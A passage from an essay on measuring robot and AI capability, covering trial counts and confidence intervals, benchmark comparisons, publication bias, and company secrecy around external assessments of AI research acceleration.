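Laboratories also use different robots and test procedures, which *X2Real* (2026) identifies as an obstacle to reproducing results. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *RoboArena* that even robots of the same model vary a little from the factory. Lighting and object layouts are hard to copy exactly. Shared tests exist, but *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (Li, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) still lists benchmark standardisation among the field's open challenges.

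π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, scored very differently on two tests. Its success rate in Arkhangelskiy's bins was 47 percent with a limit of 30 seconds per item. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports 12.7 percent for it on 11 tasks from RoboChallenge, a set of real-robot tests that includes inserting objects and multi-stage jobs. Both figures can be right because the tasks are so different.

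### How little a few trials show

The success rate is the percentage of runs that succeed. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, call it the field's dominant measure but argue that it is not enough. They want researchers to report the test conditions, use additional measures, analyse results statistically and describe how the robot fails.

If k of n trials succeed and p = k/n, the 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard range for the true success rate, has the limits

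(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

When every trial succeeds, the lower limit simplifies to n / (n + z²). For five successes in five trials it is 5 / 8.84, or about 57 percent. Larger samples narrow the range slowly:

| Successes | 95 percent Wilson interval (%) |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 38 to 96 |
| 5 of 5 | 57 to 100 |
| 9 of 10 | 60 to 98 |
| 20 of 20 | 84 to 100 |
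| 45 of 50 | 79 to 96 |
| 180 of 200 | 85 to 93 |

Other methods are more conservative. The exact binomial method puts the lower limit on the success rate at 48 percent for five successes in five trials, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a lower limit of 83.2 percent for 20 successes in 20 trials.

Comparing two policies takes far more trials than estimating the success rate of one. According to the same survey, distinguishing a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 trials per policy, at the usual 5 percent significance level and with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 20 trials each, the worse policy would score higher about one time in five.

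Arkhangelskiy reviewed 13 well-known papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per task and that none gave confidence intervals. *Mobile ALOHA*, which describes a household robot on wheels, reports 20 trials for most tasks but only five for cooking shrimp. Some totals were large, such as roughly 6,000 trials for Google's RT-2, but these were spread over many tasks, with 10 to 15 for each. An average over hundreds of tasks can be quite precise even when the figure for any one task is not. For a single task with a true success rate near 50 percent, *RoboLab* (2026) puts the uncertainty at about 30 percentage points either way with 10 trials and 10 points with 100.

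These calculations also assume that the trials are independent. A miscalibrated camera can affect every trial run in an afternoon, in which case 20 trials provide less information than the formula implies. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that the evidence for a claim that a robot can handle unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. Fifty attempts with one new mug provide good evidence about that mug but little about other unfamiliar objects.

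### Four repair jobs, five times each

Friedrich, Gulde and colleagues (2025), in *Maintenance automation*, describe a robot arm that takes machine parts apart and puts them back together. It plans each job from design data and camera images. They tested it five times on each of four jobs:

| Job | Successes | Wilson interval (%) | Mean time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a peg in a hole | 4 of 5 | 38 to 96 | 4.5 |
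| Fitting a panel with two screws | 4 of 5 | 38 to 96 | 7.8 |
| Removing and refitting a screwed cover to exchange lubricant | 5 of 5 | 57 to 100 | 8.4 |
| Exchanging a valve | 4 of 5 | 38 to 96 | 9.1 |

The perfect score on the lubricant job is no reason to think that job is easier than the others. A robot with a true success rate of 85 percent on every job would still get five out of five on any given job 44 percent of the time. Pooling the four jobs gives 17 successes in 20 attempts, with an interval from 64 to 95 percent, but that figure describes only this mix of jobs.

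In other respects the paper is a good source. Friedrich and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the robot needed no human help, and they explained all three failures. In one, sensor noise caused the robot to register too early that the peg was going in. In the other two, the screwdriving tool had trouble picking up a screw from its storage place, mostly because of the tool's mechanical design. The planning software never caused a failure. These explanations are more useful to an engineer than the 80 percent success rate alone, since a better screwdriving tool might prevent two of the three failures.

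The team posted the paper in August 2025, but the manuscript is dated January 2022. A reviewer who recorded the result as the state of robotics in 2025 would date it at least three and a half years too late.

### What to extract before rating a robot

The entries in Elliott's review of magazine articles mostly gave a task and perhaps a setting. A reader who wants to place a robot on a scale needs at least seven facts, here filled in for the valve job and for Arkhangelskiy's bins:

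| Fact | Valve exchange | Moving items between bins |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Remove two screws, an air hose and a valve, then refit them | Pick items from one bin and place them in another |
| Objects | One valve assembly | Wooden spoons, towels, scissors, batteries |
| Environment | Laboratory test rig | One workstation with fixed cameras |
| Autonomy | No human help during the run | No human help except an emergency stop |
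| Trials | 5 | 118 to 165 runs per policy, each with many items |
| Success | Whole job finished without help | Item lands in the target bin |
| Speed | About 9 minutes | About 7 times slower than a person steering the same arm |

A robot can work autonomously during a test and still have needed extensive preparation for it. None of the four policies in Arkhangelskiy's study could do the task without extra training, although developers present several of them as general-purpose. All four first had to learn from 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours of a person doing the task. The result is evidence that a robot can learn to move spoons, but not that it can move any object it finds in a bin.

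The definition of success often includes a time limit, which can greatly affect the measured success rate. In one Toyota Research Institute study, robots turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation, contrary to the researchers' expectations. A person decided when to stop the real robot, while the simulator stopped its runs at a fixed time. When the researchers applied the simulator's time limit to the real runs, the success rate fell to a low level similar to the simulator's.

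Speed comparisons also depend on how speed is measured. In Arkhangelskiy's study, a person operating the arm by remote control averaged 10.5 seconds per item, and the two best policies averaged about 77. The average counts an unrecoverable failure, such as dropping an item outside the bins, as 240 seconds, so the sevenfold gap reflects failures as well as slow movement. The top policy also varied by measure. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 had the highest success rate at 30 seconds, π0.5 had the best average relative to the person, and ACT, an older policy, most often beat the person's time. Arkhangelskiy works for Positronic Robotics, whose software ran the tests, but anyone can inspect the video and data from each run.

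### Tests with hundreds of trials

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM team, 2025), one of the most rigorous robot studies so far, tested whether practice on many tasks helps a robot learn a new one. A large behavior model is a policy trained on demonstrations of many different tasks, and the team used about 1,700 hours of them. The team then trained the model further on single tasks and compared it, on each task, with a policy trained only on that task.

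The comparison used 1,800 trials on real robots and over 47,000 in simulation. The eight real tasks ranged from putting a kiwi in the middle of a table to coring and slicing an apple and wiping the knife. Each policy attempted each real task 50 times under each set of conditions. The order was random, and the operator running a trial did not know which policy was in control. To restore the starting positions, the operator moved the objects until the live camera picture matched a stored image. Other staff rechecked about 27 percent of the trials and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3 percent of them, so scoring errors were small compared with the uncertainty from 50 trials.

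Broad practice helped overall. The policy without it failed all 50 attempts at setting a breakfast table, while the large behavior model sometimes succeeded. The model was already better with 15 percent of the demonstrations for that task. On the five new real tasks, the difference in success rate was statistically clear for only two, but the model completed clearly more of the steps on four. Partial credit gives more information per trial. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which graded scoring established a difference in 18 trials that would take 80 with pass-or-fail scoring.

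The Toyota team found that it could measure many of its effects only with more trials than are usual in robotics papers, and warned that many papers may be "measuring statistical noise." Even with 50 trials each, two policies with success rates near 50 percent would have to differ by about 27 points, by the standard formula, for a simple comparison to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

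The study's absolute success rates partly reflect its choice of tasks. The team deliberately aimed for ones that its policies would complete about half the time, because differences are easiest to see at that level. The rates therefore don't mean that robots in 2025 generally failed at half of what they tried.

In RoboArena, Atreya and colleagues let test conditions vary. Evaluators at seven universities used the same type of robot arm but chose their own tasks and scenes. For each task, an evaluator ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policies they were, and recorded a preference and a progress score from 0 to 100. A statistical model combined the 612 comparisons into a ranking of seven policies.

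To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for 612 × 7 = 4,284 trials in total. The ranking from pairs matched the full results better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. This check favours RoboArena somewhat, because the full results come from the same tasks and scenes as the pairs, while the conventional test used different ones. The larger drawback for a reviewer is that a ranking is relative, so a policy can come first among seven and still fail at most tasks. Atreya and colleagues also note that the design makes it hard to vary one condition at a time, such as the camera angle.

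Researchers have since looked for practical ways to test robots under identical conditions. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fixed the lighting, cameras and workspace for 18 real tasks on three types of two-armed robot. Policies can train on 100 demonstrations per task and then get 10 trials at each. Three people score each trial independently, without knowing which policy was used. Over all 180 trials, the uncertainty in a policy's success rate is about 7 percentage points either way, but for a single task it is still the 30 points that *RoboLab* gives for 10 trials. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheap test station made from off-the-shelf parts, and copies that people built independently gave consistent results. If other laboratories adopt stations like this, readers will be able to compare their figures directly.

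RoboDojo also has 42 simulated tasks with their own leaderboard. Mint reported 64.9 percent for Fable 5.2 on RoboDojo, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether the robot was real or simulated. It is also not evidence of progress over the 33.6 percent that *StarVLA-α* reports for its own policy on the 11 RoboChallenge tasks, because the tests differ.

### The OECD's two robot scales

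Two of the OECD's nine capability scales concern robots. The manipulation scale covers handling objects, and the robotic intelligence scale covers acting independently in the world. The OECD gives typical tasks for each level:

| Level | Manipulation | Robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moving cereal boxes from fixed places into cases | Robotic vacuuming |
| 2 | Picking up toy blocks and putting them in a container | Picking fruit |
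| 3 | Setting a table | Transporting and cleaning in a hospital |
| 4 | Unloading a dishwasher | Cooking with whatever ingredients are available |
| 5 | Helping a person to dress | Assisting a person with disabilities at home |

In November 2024 the experts rated the state of the art at level 2 on both scales. For manipulation, Elena Messina found 11 benchmark tasks that covered one or more of the lower levels, and none that covered level 4 or 5 comprehensively. Few physical benchmarks had leaderboards that compared systems over time. The makers of a robot that could reliably unload any dishwasher would therefore have had no standard test to prove it, and would have had to persuade the experts with other evidence.

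Benchmarks for robotic intelligence were also scarce. Four experts developed the robotic intelligence scale, using a literature review, workshops and interviews to reach a consensus among researchers. The scale combines six dimensions, including task complexity, uncertainty in the environment and ethical issues, and a robot may be much stronger on some than on others.

Later results fit the manipulation levels only roughly. Setting a table is a level 3 task, and Toyota's robots sometimes managed a version of it in 2025. This demonstrates a level 3 capability but would not raise the rating, because the OECD requires reliable performance. Friedrich's maintenance robot is harder to place. It put a peg in a hole four times out of five, and sliding an object into a tight spot is beyond a typical level 2 robot. But it worked from design data and handled a few known parts, which is closer to level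 1. It is unclear whether the best robots of late 2026 deserve a 3. The April result of 33.6 percent on RoboChallenge is well above the 12.7 percent for π0.5 but far from reliable.

### Papers, videos and competitions

A good paper reports the number of attempts, the conditions and the causes of failure. Peer review doesn't guarantee any of this. At least seven of the 13 papers in Arkhangelskiy's survey appeared at leading robotics conferences, so their referees evidently accepted small samples without confidence intervals.

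Company videos usually lack the number of attempts. Suppose a robot succeeds at a task 10 percent of the time and the company films 30 attempts. The chance of getting at least one success to publish is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 percent.

A video of a robot completing a task doesn't show how often the robot fails. Viewers also need to know whether the robot acted alone and whether the video was sped up or cut. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus folding a shirt, then added that it could not yet do this autonomously. The video was evidence about what the robot's hands and arms could do, but not about whether its software could control them without human help.

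An uncut video at normal speed, with a credible statement that nobody was controlling the robot, can establish a demonstrated capability as firmly as a single success reported in a paper. It may also be the only public evidence about a company's newest robot. Videos are weaker evidence when the publisher selects which runs to show. Arkhangelskiy publishes the video of every evaluated run, including the failures, which is better evidence than most tables of results.

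A success at a public competition is much harder to stage than a video. Outsiders set the tasks, and the robot has to perform at a fixed time while rival teams watch. A robot with a 10 percent success rate would probably fail its one scheduled attempt. The rules may forbid remote control, as they did at the 2011 household contest that the Bonn team won.

Luck still plays a part when many teams compete. If each of the 19 teams at that contest had a 10 percent chance of completing a task, the chance that at least one would complete it was 86 percent. A team is much less likely to win a series of different tests by luck. But competitions seldom repeat a test often enough to measure reliability, and organisers usually have to use a narrow set of tasks and settings that teams can prepare for.

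## How the choice of papers distorts the picture

Even if every paper described its machine perfectly, a reviewer would see only the machines in the sample. Selection bias is a systematic difference between those machines and all existing machines. It can arise at every step, from an engineer choosing a problem to a reviewer choosing a rating.

### The observed frontier and the true one

Anyone who reads papers to find the frontier relies on a proxy. The reviewer rates the system in each of n sampled papers and takes the highest rating:

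observed frontier = max(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ).

The true frontier also includes systems that nobody has written about. In Issues in Science and Technology, Elliott claimed only that the capabilities sampled in his magazine review marked the "rough limits" of what the research literature had demonstrated.

The error in the proxy has two parts:

observed frontier − true frontier = overrating − omission.

Overrating is the top-rated system's rating minus its true level. It grows when a coder leaves out the conditions of a test or when a result does not replicate. Omission is the true frontier minus the top-rated system's true level. It can't be negative, and it grows when the best systems are missing from the sample.

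Suppose a robot at level 3 is rated 4 because the coder forgot to mention the empty counter, while a company has an unpublished robot at level 5. The overrating raises the observed frontier by one level and the omission lowers it by two, so the observed frontier is one level too low. If the company's robot were at level 4, the two errors would cancel and the observed frontier would be right by accident. A reviewer who then corrected the rating without finding the unpublished robot would make the estimate worse.

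### Problems nobody tried and attempts that failed

The literature covers only the tasks that researchers chose to work on. In Elliott's magazine review, six of the 21 movement tasks came from games: kicking a ball, passing it between two robots, ping-pong, chess, ball-and-cup and building towers of blocks. Games suit researchers because the rules are fixed and anyone can see who won. None of the 21 tasks involved touching a person, although barbers and care assistants do so all day. The articles therefore contain no evidence about whether robots can do this, and a reader who takes the gap as inability may rate robots too low for such jobs. To avoid this, a reviewer can list the tasks before reading any papers, using a source outside AI research such as O\*NET, and mark the gaps "no evidence found."

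Failed projects also tend to disappear. This does not distort the frontier directly, since a project that failed did not set it, but it makes capability look higher when luck decides which attempts succeed. Suppose 100 teams each build a robot with a true success rate of 50 percent. Each team runs ten trials and writes a paper only if at least eight succeed. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten results, 45 contain eight successes, 10 contain nine and one contains ten. About 5 percent of the teams will therefore publish, and their average number of successes will be

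(45 × 8 + 10 × 9 + 1 × 10) / 56 ≈ 8.2.

Readers would find about five papers, all honestly reported, with an average success rate of 82 percent for robots that fail half the time. Similar selection may explain many results that other researchers cannot repeat, such as those of the recommender systems that lost to well-tuned older methods. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the number of trials in advance and reporting the outcome whatever it is. Reviewers can withhold the highest ratings until a new set of trials, preferably by another team, confirms the result.

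### What employers let researchers publish

A company may stop an engineer from publishing a finished paper on a working system because it wants to keep the result from competitors. This makes the frontier look less advanced than it is, and the effect is probably largest at the companies with the best systems. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that most research happens inside the leading laboratories, so outsiders find it hard to judge how fast AI is improving.

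METR's investigation of Anthropic allows a rare comparison of a company's public and private records. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to staff, training data records, computing figures and results from unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

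Part of the evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR estimated 1.9 times and explained that its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training between July and October 2026.

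Leaving out the unreleased models lowered the estimate by about a tenth. That difference is small compared with the 95 percent confidence interval around 1.9, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it can still change the interpretation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump, at a model called Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. That explanation no longer fits once the internal models are added.

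Secrecy probably distorts estimates of the frontier's level more than estimates of its rate of growth, because the estimated rate is wrong only when the delay between private and public models changes. If a company's best private model were always six months ahead of its best public one, the public record would be six months out of date but would still give the right rate of progress.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted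 evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check which interpretation is best, so they have to trust METR's judgement on the points where it mattered most.

A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

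Companies can also leave a misleading impression in their own reports. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ..." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's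 early warning threshold.

The problem predates that report. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on unpublished tests, monitoring and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, quotes Anthropic's explanation of a recent jump in its models' abilities. The company attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It said that interviews with the people involved were its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public.

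OpenAI has adopted partly similar rules. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research. thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms offer some protection against the suppression of bad news, but less against the omission of technical advances, which a company would want to hide from its rivals.

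The evidence for a general decline in openness is weaker than it first appears. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models and their business. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. However, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that the indicators changed for the first time in 2025, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) adds that several became stricter. The set of companies changed too, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI among the newcomers. A clearer sign of decline is a company that stops disclosing something it used to disclose, such as AI21 Labs, which gave its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

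The index also measures what companies document, not the abilities they keep hidden. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish test results for their main models, but often with too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Such gaps are little evidence of unreported abilities, but they make overrating more likely, because a model may have been trained on the test questions.

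When a company doesn't publish, a reviewer can still include assessors' reports in the sample and record which evidence is missing from them. If the company later releases a model, the reviewer can add the date its training finished to the record. Over time, the record would show how long companies keep their best models private.

### What editors, searches and raters miss

Editors want something new, so abilities that have become routine drop out of the literature. Supermarket self-checkout and the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, were already on the market when Elliott wrote his essay. He mentions both when discussing jobs, but his lists of research systems include neither. Someone who read only the lists would underestimate everyday technology. The simplest remedy is to keep a running record of every confirmed ability and to add product manuals and test reports for the ordinary ones. The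 preference for novelty can also make technology look more capable than it is, if an editor chooses a surprising result over a careful repeat of an old one.

The search for papers affects the frontier more predictably, because missing a paper can lower the observed maximum or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. The loss can be severe if the search excludes the places where the best results appear. Of the 71 quantitative results and similar events in Costa's audit, only six came from peer-reviewed publications. Ten came from preprints, one from a vendor, and 54 from laboratory releases, a group that includes METR's measurements. A search restricted to peer-reviewed work would have missed 65 of them. The proportion may differ elsewhere, but the remedy is still to search several kinds of venue.

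Finally, errors in rating the systems can go in either direction, but the highest rating is likely to be too high. Suppose 15 systems are all really at level 3, and one rater's errors are random with a standard deviation of half a level. The highest of the 15 ratings will average about 3.9. Averaging the ratings of two people whose errors are independent lowers this to about 3.6. Spenner's complaint about the single rater in the 2007 pilot study therefore applies more strongly to the frontier than to the typical system.

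Using a language model to rate the papers creates another problem. Costa cites research in which the same answers received different scores when the researchers replaced the model that judged them. If a reviewer rates the papers from 2024 with one model and the papers from 2026 with its successor, the change of model can look like a change in AI and robotics capability. The same model should rate both sets, in mixed order.

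### Larger samples find better systems

The number of papers affects the observed frontier even when all the ratings are correct. Suppose the systems in a field vary in ability according to a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If Φ(x) is the chance that one system is below x, the chance that all n sampled systems are below x is Φ(x)ⁿ. The expected maximum is therefore

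E = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and the integral runs over all values of x. For independent draws, the results are:

| Papers in the sample | Expected highest ability (standard deviations above average) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

If the average system is at level 2 and the standard deviation is one level, the best of 15 systems will be at about level 3.7 and the best of 1,000 at about 5.2. A reviewer who read 15 papers from the 2000s and 1,000 from the 2020s would see the best system improve by a level and a half even if there had been no progress between the two periods.

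When systems differ in quality, a larger sample is more likely to include the rare good ones, so the best of 1,000 systems is a better guide to the true frontier than the best of 15. It is a mistake to compare the two as if both samples were equally likely to include the best systems. This effect is different from luck in benchmark scores, which can produce new records even among equally good systems.

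The growth of the literature makes this mistake easy. The number of robotics preprints posted to arXiv each quarter rose from 80 in early 2015 to over 3,100 in early 2026. Under the same assumptions, that increase alone would make the best system in a quarter's preprints appear about 1.1 standard deviations better.

Comparing equal numbers of papers from each period removes this effect. With 50 randomly chosen papers from each, the expected maximum is 2.2 standard deviations above average in both periods, so it differs between them only if the underlying distribution does. A reviewer who has 1,000 papers from one period and 50 from another can repeatedly draw 50 at random from the larger set and average the maximums of those draws. This uses all the papers without giving the larger set an advantage.

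Even when nothing has changed, the maximum ratings of two samples of 50 papers will typically differ by about half a standard deviation by chance. The 90th percentile, the rating that one paper in ten exceeds, is usually steadier and does not keep rising as the sample grows. It describes very good systems rather than the best one, so a study should report both it and the maximum.

When the number of minor papers grows, taking the same number of papers from each period can also miss the frontier. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 papers in one period describe systems at the frontier. A random sample of 50 has about a 64 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the next period has 2,000 papers and still only 20 describe frontier systems, the chance falls to about 40 percent. The frontier might then seem to drop only because people wrote more papers. Random samples of equal size are best for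 measuring trends, but finding the frontier also requires a direct search for the most capable systems, with those results kept separate.

### Papers ahead of practice and papers behind the frontier

Elliott expected research articles to appear decades before the technology they described came into wide use. Gringras and Salahshoor found that researchers usually test models that other models have already surpassed. Both can be right, because Elliott was writing about papers that describe new technology, while Gringras and Salahshoor were writing about papers that test existing models.

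Most of the articles in Elliott's sample were about systems that researchers had built. A trash-collecting robot described in such an article may be the only one of its kind, with the whole diffusion lag still ahead. The article is an early signal, but Elliott warned that it does not show when the technology will be widely used.

In an applied evaluation, researchers test somebody else's product. A doctor who wants to know how well a chatbot answers patients' questions usually has to wait until the chatbot is available, then run the study and get it through review. Even quick work becomes dated during this process. Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of *NEJM AI*, a medical journal whose first issue came out in January 2024. Researchers had submitted the manuscripts for that issue in early 2023, when the leading models were GPT-3.5 and the newly released GPT-4. The audit does not establish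 why researchers chose the models they did, but lists publication delays and lack of access as possible reasons.

The comparisons also measure different things. Elliott measured the distance from a paper to the ordinary workplace, whereas the audit measured the distance from a tested model to the best one available. If researchers test GPT-4 in a hospital in 2026, the model is far behind the best available, but the study may be well ahead of practice in hospitals that use no language model.

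Mixing papers that present new systems with papers that test products can produce a false trend. Suppose new systems average level 4, tested products average level 3, and neither average changes. If the share of product tests in the sample rises from 20 to 70 percent, the overall average falls from 3.8 to 3.3, and a reviewer would wrongly see a decline. The two kinds of paper need separate samples. Papers by builders are mainly useful for finding new abilities, and product tests for finding out how well those abilities work in applied settings.

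For the newest language models, papers of both kinds may come too late. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's employees were already using unreleased models in their research when METR investigated. In informal polls, they estimated that the most capable one made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae notes that METR treated this number as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and faster individual work need not speed up the whole company equally. But employees were regularly using the models before anyone outside the company could buy them or write a paper about them. This does not fit Elliott's sequence, in which practical use follows publication by decades.

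### A study design that answers the objections

Suppose a team wants to know whether robots became better at handling objects between 2024–25 and 2026–27. Before reading any papers, the team would publish its list of tasks, rating rules and planned analysis. One question in Costa's audit is whether researchers have stated what they intend to measure. The team would have to choose between measuring the best robot in existence, the best published robot and the typical published robot, because each needs different evidence.

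In each period, the team would draw 25 papers at random from each of four kinds of venue: journals, conferences, preprint archives and company technical reports. With fixed quotas, a general move from journals to preprints would not look like progress. If the same robot appeared in several papers, the team would count it once and replace the duplicates with other papers from the same venue. With 100 systems per period, the team would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 38 percent in the share that could do a given task. Detecting smaller changes would require more papers. The team would also collect two separate samples of the same size, one of product evaluations and one of results from a direct search for the best systems.

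Two people would rate each system independently, without seeing the date or the laboratory's name, and with papers from both periods shuffled together. A robot's appearance may still reveal its age, so the blinding would be imperfect. When the raters disagreed, a third person could settle the rating, but the published data should include both original ratings so that readers can see whether the trend depends on one person's judgement.

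Each entry would record the test conditions, number of trials, evaluation date, human help and reported limitations, plus the elicitation settings if a language model was involved. If the paper omitted any of these, the team would enter "not stated" and write to the researchers for the missing information. The team should not assume a missing date without showing how other assumptions change the result. If a scale or benchmark changed between the periods, the team would have to link the versions using a set of systems tested on both. The team would also repeat the analysis without its largest source, to see whether one laboratory or testing programme had produced the trend.

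The coverage check could use two people who search separately. Suppose one finds 300 relevant papers, the other finds 200, and 120 appear on both lists. The second searcher has found 120 of the first one's 300 papers, or 40 percent. If that rate applies to the whole literature, the 200 papers are 40 percent of the total, which is therefore

300 × 200 / 120 = 500.

Together the searchers have found 380 different papers, or 76 percent of the estimated total. The 2026 audit estimated its own coverage at about 60 percent in two topics. If both searchers overlook the same papers, such as those in Chinese, the estimated total will be too low and the coverage will look better than it is. Asking a specialist in each neglected area for ten important papers, and counting how many are on the searchers' lists, would help expose such gaps.

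The team has to look for unpublished failures as well as unpublished successes. To find failures, it could ask competition organisers for every entrant's results, and ask the researchers in the sample which tasks they tried but left out. To find withheld successes, it could ask companies whether they have a more capable system than any they have described, when they finished it, and whether an outside assessor has seen it. If a company answered yes but refused to give details, the team could not rate the system, but it would know that its observed frontier for that company was too low. It could also report how many companies gave that answer and how many declined to reply.
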